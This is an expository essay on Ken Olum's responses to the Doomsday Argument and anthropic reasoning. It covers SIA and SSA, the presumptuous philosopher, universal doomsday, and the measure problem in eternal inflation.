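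SSA also depends on the choice of reference class. Suppose a coin toss produces ten humans if it lands heads, and the same ten humans plus 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. You know that you are human. If chimpanzees belong in your reference class, you would probably have been one after tails, so heads is 99% likely. If they don't, heads stays at 50%. Under SSA, you would therefore need to know how intelligent chimpanzees are to work out how the coin landed, even though you already know that you aren't one. Under SIA, heads is 50% likely either way.

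The strangest cases seem to give people power over nature. Olum supposes that a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would badly damage the Earth but leave survivors. Humanity firmly resolves to colonize space if the star explodes, and only then, which would multiply the number of people who ever live by 1,000. By doomsday reasoning, an explosion would make us improbably early humans, so its probability drops from 90% to about 0.9%. The calculation is the same if the star's fate is already settled but the light that would reveal it has not yet reached Earth. Bostrom had described such cases and argued that they are less bad than they look. Olum thought it easier to reject the reasoning that leads to them.

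Ćirković replied that backward causation is contradictory only if an effect can prevent its own cause, as when a time traveller kills his grandfather, and that this can't happen here. He also warned that our intuitions about cause and time are unreliable. But Olum's argument doesn't require a contradiction, only that nobody should become confident of a clear sky by planning colonies.

Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, develops this side of Olum's case. He imagines a device that destroys the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47. If survival would multiply the number of people who ever live by 1,000, doomsday reasoning raises the probability of a 47 from 2% to about 95%. Adelstein argues that every alternative to SIA has this problem, because an early birth rank favours a small total population and only a matching preference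 for large populations can offset that.

### Gott's version and the Broadway test

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a version of the argument in 1993 that uses time instead of birth rank. If you come across something at a random moment in its life, there is a 95% chance that you are not in the first or last 2.5% of it. Its future should therefore be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. A species 200,000 years old should then last between about 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more.

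Following earlier critics, Olum found two mistakes in Gott's argument. Gott first used no prior, and later used one that fits no ordinary phenomenon. He also overlooked that long-lived things are more likely to be around when someone looks. Correcting for this adds a factor proportional to lifetime, which cancels Gott's preference for short lifetimes just as SIA cancels the doomsday shift. For example, a physicist can't use a radioactive nucleus's age to predict how much longer it will last, but without the factor Gott's method would predict too short a life. This example doesn't settle the dispute about SIA, though, because all the nuclei are real.

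Gott had also predicted the runs of Broadway shows, with apparent success, so Olum checked the shows that opened between June 1970 and May 1990. The number of shows with a given running time T peaks at around 50 to 100 days on a logarithmic scale and then falls roughly as T^(−1.7). Gott's two mistakes together amount to assuming T^(−2), which is close enough for long-running shows. For new ones the rule fails. It gives a show that has been open for four days a 97.5% chance of closing within 4 × 39 = 156 days, and the actual figure was 78%. (The figure of 44 days in some copies of the paper doesn't fit this multiplication.)

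Olum thought that we can learn little from humanity's past about many of the dangers ahead. We have the technology to destroy ourselves and lack good safeguards, and the number of people who lived before we had that technology hardly affects the danger. If we get through this period, we may colonize the galaxy and last a very long time, so he thought humanity was more likely to end early or very late than at some time in between. He added that he did not want his paper to make anyone unconcerned about the future.

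### The price of SIA

Leslie's main counterexample is L. S. Marochnik's suggestion that planets form only around stars at a particular distance from the centre of the galaxy, where stars keep pace with the spiral arms. The Sun is close to that distance. Leslie argued that this surely supports the theory, but that SIA makes the theory less probable from the start because it allows so few observers. Suppose that one star in a hundred is at the right distance and that the theory otherwise looks as good as a rival on which planets are everywhere. SIA makes the rival 100 times more probable, and the Sun's position then favours Marochnik's theory by the same factor. The two theories end up equally probable, even though Marochnik's made a successful prediction that could easily have failed.

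Olum admitted that this is counterintuitive but accepted it. If half of a group of otherwise similar galaxies have planets everywhere and half have them only at the special distance, both types have equally many planets at that distance, so someone who lives there has no reason to think they are in one type rather than the other. He thought that rival theories should work the same way. Ćirković objected that this begs the question, because SIA itself is the only reason to think Marochnik's theory unlikely in advance. The galaxy comparison therefore persuades only someone who already counts possible observers like actual ones. However, Olum can't easily give the case up, because it is the Doomsday Argument with a place in the galaxy instead of a place in history.

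The conclusion of Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" thought experiment is harder to accept. Physicists have two candidate theories of everything, equally supported by theoretical considerations. One predicts a trillion trillion observers, and the other predicts a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher says the experiment is unnecessary, because our existence makes the second theory a trillion times more likely.

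Olum accepted that the philosopher is right if the theories are about equally likely before anyone counts observers, but he suggested that they may not be. If a stranger offers you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today, you will probably refuse, and you will also refuse if he offers ten million. Your trust must therefore fall at least as fast as the promised sum rises. Perhaps a theory's prior probability should likewise fall in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. That would cancel the effect of SIA, and the physicists would still need their experiment.

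The comparison is weak because a swindler has a motive to raise his offer and can do so freely, and nothing similar applies to a cosmological theory. Bostrom and Ćirković add that Occam's razor favors simple theories, not small amounts of matter, and that cosmologists are not reluctant to believe in a vast universe. Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, points out that the discount changes the story, in which the theories start out equally likely. Olum only "bites the bullet" on the story itself, accepting its conclusion.

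Monton, who also defends SIA, offers a different escape. He argues that you can run the Doomsday Argument without your birth rank, using any description that fits you and applies to the same number of people under both hypotheses. His example is being alone at a certain address in Lexington, Kentucky, during one minute of April 2002. If the two theories of everything agree on the number of observers in some such region, the philosopher's location favours the smaller universe by a factor of a trillion, which cancels his argument for the larger one. Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, argues that this fails. Assuming equal numbers is certainly easier to justify for human futures, which differ only in later people, than for universes, because a larger universe has more places where a matching observer could exist.

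### Does the discount bring doomsday back?

Bostrom and Ćirković also changed the story so that Olum's discount no longer helps. The two new theories agree about the size of the universe, but one predicts a trillion times more observers per unit of volume. The philosopher bets on that theory at ten to one and loses when the experiment favours the other. The experiment is wrong one time in a million, but he started with odds of a trillion to one, so he still favours his theory by a million to one and bets again. The discount would prevent this only if it depended on the number of observers instead of the amount of space.

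That version restores the Doomsday Argument in full when applied to human populations. The long future has 1,000 times as many people, so the discount divides its weight by 1,000, SIA multiplies it by 1,000, and your birth rank divides it by 1,000 again. The net effect is to divide its weight by 1,000, which raises the probability of the short future from 10% to 99%. Olum's original discount avoids this because the universe is the same size in both human futures, but he can't use it to answer the second story.

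He could perhaps apply the stronger discount only to rival theories and exempt chance events, since God's coin is fair however many people depend on the outcome. If we knew the chances of extinction, this would keep the discount from making a long human future less probable, but we mostly don't know them. Whether technological species tend to destroy themselves is a general fact about the world, more like a theory than a coin toss. Discounting the hopeful answer, that they don't, would bring back some of the shift toward early extinction.

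Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, bases a solution on this distinction between chances and theories. He starts from the rule that your degree of belief should usually match the chances you know, and adapts it for people who are unsure who or where they are. The adapted rule removes the doomsday shift, and Thomas prefers the principle he derives from it to SIA. Because that principle deals with chances, it does not automatically favour the more populous of two fundamental theories. This seems the most promising way to keep Olum's verdict on the coin without accepting the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion, but the prior probabilities of theories must still be settled by other means.

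In the newest treatment, *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) want to avoid the philosopher's conclusion, but they keep the doomsday shift. Their evidence is that a person with exactly your memories exists, and that you are this person out of all N observers. If the description of the person leaves out birth rank, the first part of the evidence contributes SIA's factor of N. Learning the rank then cancels that factor, as in Olum's calculation, but the second part contributes another factor of 1/N, which gives the same result as the discount on observers.

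Brewer and colleagues also argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect substantive conclusions, as long as the class is at least as broad as the question. By that rule, the 990 chimpanzees belong in the class however intelligent they are, and the coin probably landed heads. On their account, existence by itself shows only that the universe was likely to produce at least one observer. They therefore accept the jump between zero observers and one, which Olum considered a reason to reject this kind of view.

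## Where did his reasoning lead in an infinite universe?

Olum's reply to the Doomsday Argument deals with people who might have existed. In three later papers, he asked what to expect if the actual universe already contains unlimited numbers of every possible kind of observer, as eternal inflation implies. In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* (2004), he argued that we should then expect to live in a civilization much larger than ours.

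### One observer in 100 million

Some Sun-like stars formed billions of years before the Sun, so some civilizations could have started billions of years before ours. In an infinite universe, some of them must have filled their galaxies. Our galaxy has about 10¹¹ stars. If 1% of them have a suitable planet, and each planet has roughly the Earth's population of 10¹⁰, a galactic civilization would have 10¹⁹ members, a billion times as many as ours.

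Olum assumed that 90% of the civilizations existing today are small. He considered this cautious, since a civilization probably doesn't stay small for long before it dies out or spreads. Even so, only about one observer in 100 million lives in a small civilization. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which treats you as a random actual observer, you should be almost certain that you live in a large one. The fraction in small civilizations may be even lower, because a large civilization might spread over 10⁷ galaxies, or use most of its stars' light and so support 10⁹ times as many people around each star. Olum therefore put the share of observers in civilizations like ours at one in a billion or less.

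He went through ten possible explanations. The most drastic is to give up anthropic reasoning, but he thought science could not do without it. His example was the Higgs particle, which physicists had not yet found. They had ruled out a mass of 75 GeV because their accelerators would have produced many Higgs particles of that mass. But production is a matter of chance, so somewhere in an infinite universe an unlucky civilization's accelerators produce none, even though the mass is 75 GeV. If we can't assume that we are typical, we might be that civilization, and no observation could rule out a theory.

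Vilenkin's principle of mediocrity counts civilizations instead of people, which would remove the puzzle. Olum objected that nobody is surprised to live in a large galaxy, although dwarf galaxies are more numerous, because the large ones contain most of the stars. A finite universe could also remove the puzzle, but only if it contained no more than about ten civilizations. We might also be a lost colony that has forgotten its parent civilization, but civilizations that stayed united would expand faster and still contain most of the people.

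Olum thought the most reasonable explanation was that many obstacles act together. Perhaps 10% of civilizations survive nuclear war, 10% of those survive nanotechnology, 10% of those still consist of separate individuals, and 10% of those decide to colonize their galaxies. With nine such obstacles, one civilization in a billion would become large, and about half of all observers would live in small ones. Olum called this "somewhat of a stretch". If successful civilizations typically filled 10⁷ galaxies, it would take sixteen obstacles.

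In *Too Early?*, Ćirković suggested that large civilizations have not had time to form. Gamma-ray bursts, which can destroy life across much of a galaxy, used to be more frequent, and the heavy elements that rocky planets need used to be scarcer. In his model, the chance that a small civilization becomes large grows with cosmic time t in proportion to 1 − exp(−t/τ), where τ measures how slowly conditions improve.

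The effect is real but far too weak. If the chance eventually reaches 10%, τ must be about 10⁸ times as long as t to cancel a population ratio of a billion. For a t of 10 billion years, that is 10¹⁸ years. Ćirković also cites an estimate that the median age of Earth-like planets in our galaxy is 6.4 billion years, so more than half of them are older than the Earth. According to Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), a species spreading at 1% of the speed of light could reach most of the galaxy in about 10 million years. Ćirković adds that there may be several slow steps on the way to a large civilization. That could work, but it is close to Olum's own explanation.

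### Is everyone in some rare class?

Ho and Monton (2004), in *Anthropic reasoning does not conflict with observation*, denied that there was anything to explain. Their imagined observer Barb measures her living space as 917.354628 square feet. Fewer than one observer in a billion has exactly that much space, but this gives her no reason to doubt any theory, because every possible result was equally improbable. Blaine, whose civilization has colonized exactly 17,000 galaxies, also belongs to a tiny minority. Similarly, a radioactive atom may have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of decaying in the next five minutes, but if it decays after three, that does not refute quantum mechanics.

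They are right that improbability alone doesn't refute a theory. Olum had written that we must reject a theory when its predictions fail at the level of one in a billion, which is false as a general rule. But an improbable observation does count against a theory if a rival theory makes it probable. No sensible rival predicts 917.354628 square feet. In our case, the obvious rival is that almost all civilizations stay small, which makes our situation nearly certain. Our observation favours this rival by a factor of about 10⁸, so someone who had given it one chance in a million should now favour it by about 100 to 1.

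Ho and Monton accept this kind of reasoning. They discuss an imaginary "Theory Y", which predicts that all civilizations are small, and agree that our situation supports it, though perhaps not enough to make it the more likely theory. They see nothing surprising in Olum's argument if this is all he means. But a factor of 10⁸ should surprise anyone who expected large civilizations to be common, so Olum's puzzle remains even after their reply corrects his rule.

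The self-indication assumption (SIA), by which your existence favours hypotheses with more observers, might do better. Olum left it out of this paper because the puzzle arises without it, and he did not say whether it would help. A universe in which 10% of civilizations become large has about 10⁸ times as many observers per civilization as one in which almost none do, so SIA favours it by that factor. Our place in a small civilization favours the second universe by nearly the same factor. The two factors cancel almost exactly, as in Olum's reply to the Doomsday Argument, and leave a ratio of 0.9 between the first universe and the second, because 90% of civilizations are small in the first and nearly all are small in the second.

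With SIA, our situation would still be unusual in a universe full of large civilizations, but it would no longer be evidence against such a universe. However, both universes contain infinitely many observers, so SIA has to be applied to the density of observers instead of their number. SIA also favours theories in which large civilizations contain many people who wrongly think they live in small ones, which would make the lost colony harder to dismiss.

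### Doomsday for civilizations in general

Without SIA, the natural conclusion is that civilizations rarely grow large, so ours probably won't either. Olum, Vilenkin and the philosopher Joshua Knobe called this result "universal doomsday" in their 2006 paper *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*. They also discussed what an infinite universe means for ethics.

They first showed that the traditional Doomsday Argument fails if there are many civilizations. A long-lived civilization has more people than a short-lived one, but no more people with your early birth rank. You therefore can't infer from your rank which kind you live in, and the chance that ours will last is the fraction of civilizations that last. This is Olum's earlier cancellation, but it doesn't need SIA because all the extra observers really exist. Your rank is still evidence about the fraction itself. If many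 civilizations were long-lived, almost everyone would live late in one of them. You live early, so long-lived civilizations are probably rare, and ours is as unlikely to last as the others.

This changes which dangers deserve more worry. An asteroid on a collision course with the Earth threatens only us, and anthropic reasoning doesn't give us grounds to consider it more likely. But if planetary systems usually form with far more asteroids than we have detected, civilizations everywhere die sooner, and the argument raises the probability we should assign to that possibility. Knobe and colleagues noted that SIA would cancel the universal doomsday argument too, but they set SIA aside as controversial.

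Gerig accepted the conclusion but found a mistake in the calculation. Knobe and colleagues use S in their priors to mean that a randomly chosen civilization is short-lived, but in the probabilities they multiply these by, S means that our own civilization is short-lived. Gerig proposed comparing theories about the fraction of long-lived civilizations instead. He also argued that the doomsday conclusion holds under his own version of SIA. He assumed that the number of possible people is finite, so once the universe is large enough for all of them to exist, adding observers no longer makes your existence more likely. He conceded that the argument fails if possible people always far outnumber actual ones.

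The correction makes a large difference. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, let f be the fraction of civilizations that are long-lived and R the number of people in a long-lived civilization divided by the number in a short-lived one. The probability that a random observer finds himself as early as we do is 1/(1 + f(R − 1)). If every value of f is equally likely beforehand, the chance that our civilization lasts is

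P = 1/ln R − 1/(R − 1).

For R = 1,000,000 this is about 7%. The traditional argument, starting from the same 50% chance of survival, gives a much lower figure, one in a million, because it in effect allows only two values of f, 0 and 1. If intermediate values are possible, our early rank shifts the probability towards small fractions but spreads it about evenly over the six tenfold ranges between one in a million and 1. The top range, from a tenth to 1, keeps about a sixth of the probability and accounts for most of our chance of survival.

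A different prior can make the outlook far worse. With two independent threats and a uniform prior for surviving each, the chance is about 1%. Gerig and colleagues also considered an unknown number of threats, each of which destroys half the civilizations that face it. Suppose we expect about three. If the prior for larger numbers falls off very fast, like the tail of a bell curve, the chance of survival is about 2%. If each additional threat is instead three-quarters as likely as the one before, and R is a billion, the chance is 4 in a million. Before anyone considers birth rank, both priors give about 40%. (The paper prints 0.8, but its formulas give 0.4.)

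The difference comes from scenarios that seem negligible at first. For example, the slower prior gives exactly thirty threats a probability of about 1 in 20,000. Only about one civilization in a billion survives thirty threats, so about half of all observers in that universe live as early as we do. Our birth rank is therefore very strong evidence for such a universe over one where long-lived civilizations are common. The 7% depends on how much probability one gives to very small fractions of civilizations growing large, and nobody has data on that. Gerig and colleagues considered the uniform prior a fair expression of ignorance and concluded that the fraction probably doesn't exceed a few percent. They advised spending considerable resources on averting known threats and on colonizing space.

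All these figures assume that SIA is false, though the three authors say they disagree among themselves about it. The figures also assume that the universe is finite, or that someone has solved the problems of infinite ones, because otherwise "the fraction of civilizations" has no definite meaning.

### Three observers and one blue card

That second assumption raises a difficult problem. Olum's earlier papers could find the fraction of civilizations of each type in a single pocket universe by counting inside a very large sphere and letting the sphere grow. This works because conditions are about the same everywhere in the pocket universe. Conditions vary across eternal inflation as a whole, and the fraction can depend on the order of counting. Guth and Vanchurin (2011), in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, illustrate this with whole numbers. Half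 of them are even when counted as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, but only a third are even when counted as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, although no number is missing.

Cosmologists therefore need a measure, a rule that assigns probabilities to observations in an infinite universe. They have proposed many, usually judging each by its predictions. Olum (2012), in *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?*, asked instead what every measure should satisfy, and proposed two axioms:

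1. If you receive no new information between two times, and every observer who exists at either time exists at both, your probabilities should stay the same.
2. If indistinguishable observers are together, they should agree on the chance of events that they can all observe.

The first axiom makes an exception for death and duplication. If you wake up after dangerous surgery, you learn that your illness was probably minor, because otherwise you would probably have died.

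Olum then imagined a machine that creates three observers every hour, forever. In each group, one observer has a blue card in his pocket and two have red cards, but none of them has looked. The three share an apartment and can talk to each other. They know that exactly one of them has the blue card but cannot tell who, so by the second axiom each must give himself a 1/3 chance of having it.

Later the observers return to their bedrooms, and the machine silently moves the rooms into two-bedroom apartments. It pairs the two red observers from hour 1 with the blue observers from hours 1 and 2, the two from hour 2 with the blue observers from hours 3 and 4, and so on. Time runs more slowly in some rooms, so that both partners' clocks read 12:30 when the doors open. Every pair has one blue card, and nobody is left over. The two observers in each apartment must now give themselves a 1/2 chance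 of having the blue card. But everyone knew the procedure from the start and has learned nothing since, so the first axiom requires them to stay at 1/3, and no measure can satisfy both axioms.

The trick fails with finitely many observers, because there are twice as many red cards as blue ones, so some observers with red cards would have no partner. The model universe grows steadily, while an inflating universe grows exponentially, but Olum gave a version with exponential growth that has the same result.

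### Does time end, or can probabilities drift?

Many measures count only events before some cutoff time, then move the cutoff ever later. Some observers are always alive at the cutoff, and in an exponentially growing universe their share does not shrink as the cutoff moves. In *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* (2010), Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues concluded that the cutoff must be physically real. They argued that without it, there is no well-defined set of events from which to calculate probabilities. For one popular measure, they calculated a 50% chance that time ends within the next 3.7 billion years.

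This solves the card puzzle. Suppose time ends just before the machine's eleventh step. By then it has created 30 observers, and 10 of them, all with red cards, reach the end before they find a partner. Anyone who sees the doors open at 12:30 has learned that time has not ended for him, so he can change his estimate from 1/3 to 1/2.

Olum agreed that the solution is consistent, but only because it makes the universe finite, and a finite universe doesn't need a measure. He saw no reason to invent a cutoff to handle an infinite universe and then declare it a physical boundary. One could just as well conclude that inflation isn't eternal, or that we live in a simulation on a large but finite computer. Bousso and colleagues credit him with suggesting earlier that a cutoff could be read as a physical boundary. His objection is convincing, since our inability to calculate probabilities in an infinite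 universe is not evidence that the universe is finite.

Guth, Olum's doctoral supervisor, and Vitaly Vanchurin kept both the cutoff method and endless time. They point out that half of the whole numbers up to any limit are too large to double without passing it, yet every whole number can be doubled, because the limit is only a tool for calculation. The drawback is that probabilities can change with time alone. Suppose a fair coin determines whether you sleep for a minute or an hour, and the multiverse grows ninefold in the 59 minutes between the two waking times. At any cutoff, nine times as many people have woken from short naps as from long ones, because more experiments began recently. When you wake, you should therefore be 90% sure that your nap was short. If you go back to sleep without learning the answer and wake again just after the hour is over, your confidence should return to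 50%.

Olum answered with a thought experiment. You are standing outside your house at noon and know that one of its two doors is locked. You live in a multiverse where, under the measure, the front door now has a 99% chance of being the unlocked one, but from ten seconds past noon the back door will have that chance instead. Nobody touches the locks. At one second past noon a hungry tiger appears, and each door is a ten-second run away. If you run to the front door, you know that when you arrive you will be almost sure it is locked. If you run to the back door, as Olum thinks Guth and Vanchurin would advise, you are relying on a door that you now believe is locked to save your life. He considered both choices nonsense. There would be no paradox if a timer switched the locks, or if most of the worlds with an unlocked front door were about to end.

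The tiger example does not prove a contradiction, because Guth and Vanchurin show that bets based on their probabilities break even on average over the multiverse, provided that everyone considers when each bet pays out. They claim only that the method is consistent, not that it is correct, and the effect would be much too small to notice under the measure they find promising. But someone running from a tiger wants to know whether his door is open, and the answer cannot depend on how many copies of him are at an earlier stage of the same run. The first axiom seems a reasonable requirement for anything meant to guide decisions.

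Some measures do obey both axioms in certain cases. They first choose a pocket universe and then an observer within it, so no cutoff interrupts anyone's life. But a pocket's whole future includes infinitely many Boltzmann brains, minds that form by chance in empty space with false memories, so counting all of it implies that you are probably one of them. Collisions between pockets also destroy the uniformity that these measures rely on. Olum concluded that probabilities in an infinite universe need new ideas.

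Cosmologists have not agreed on a solution to the measure problem. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, calls it unsolved, and *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) counts it among the weaknesses of inflation. But *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) says that most approaches lead to similar conclusions and that the problem is less severe if all regions end up in the same vacuum. Researchers choose a measure and work with it. *Axiverse Lampposts* (2026), for example, weighs possible amounts of dark matter by counting observers in a "causal patch", the same kind of region for which Bousso and colleagues obtained their figure of 3.7 billion years.

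*Breaking Eternal Inflation* (2025) questions whether inflation is eternal. According to this paper, the usual derivation mistakes quantum uncertainty for real random fluctuations, and without such fluctuations nothing keeps inflation going forever. Inflation could still be eternal in theories where quantum states collapse spontaneously, because there the fluctuations are real.
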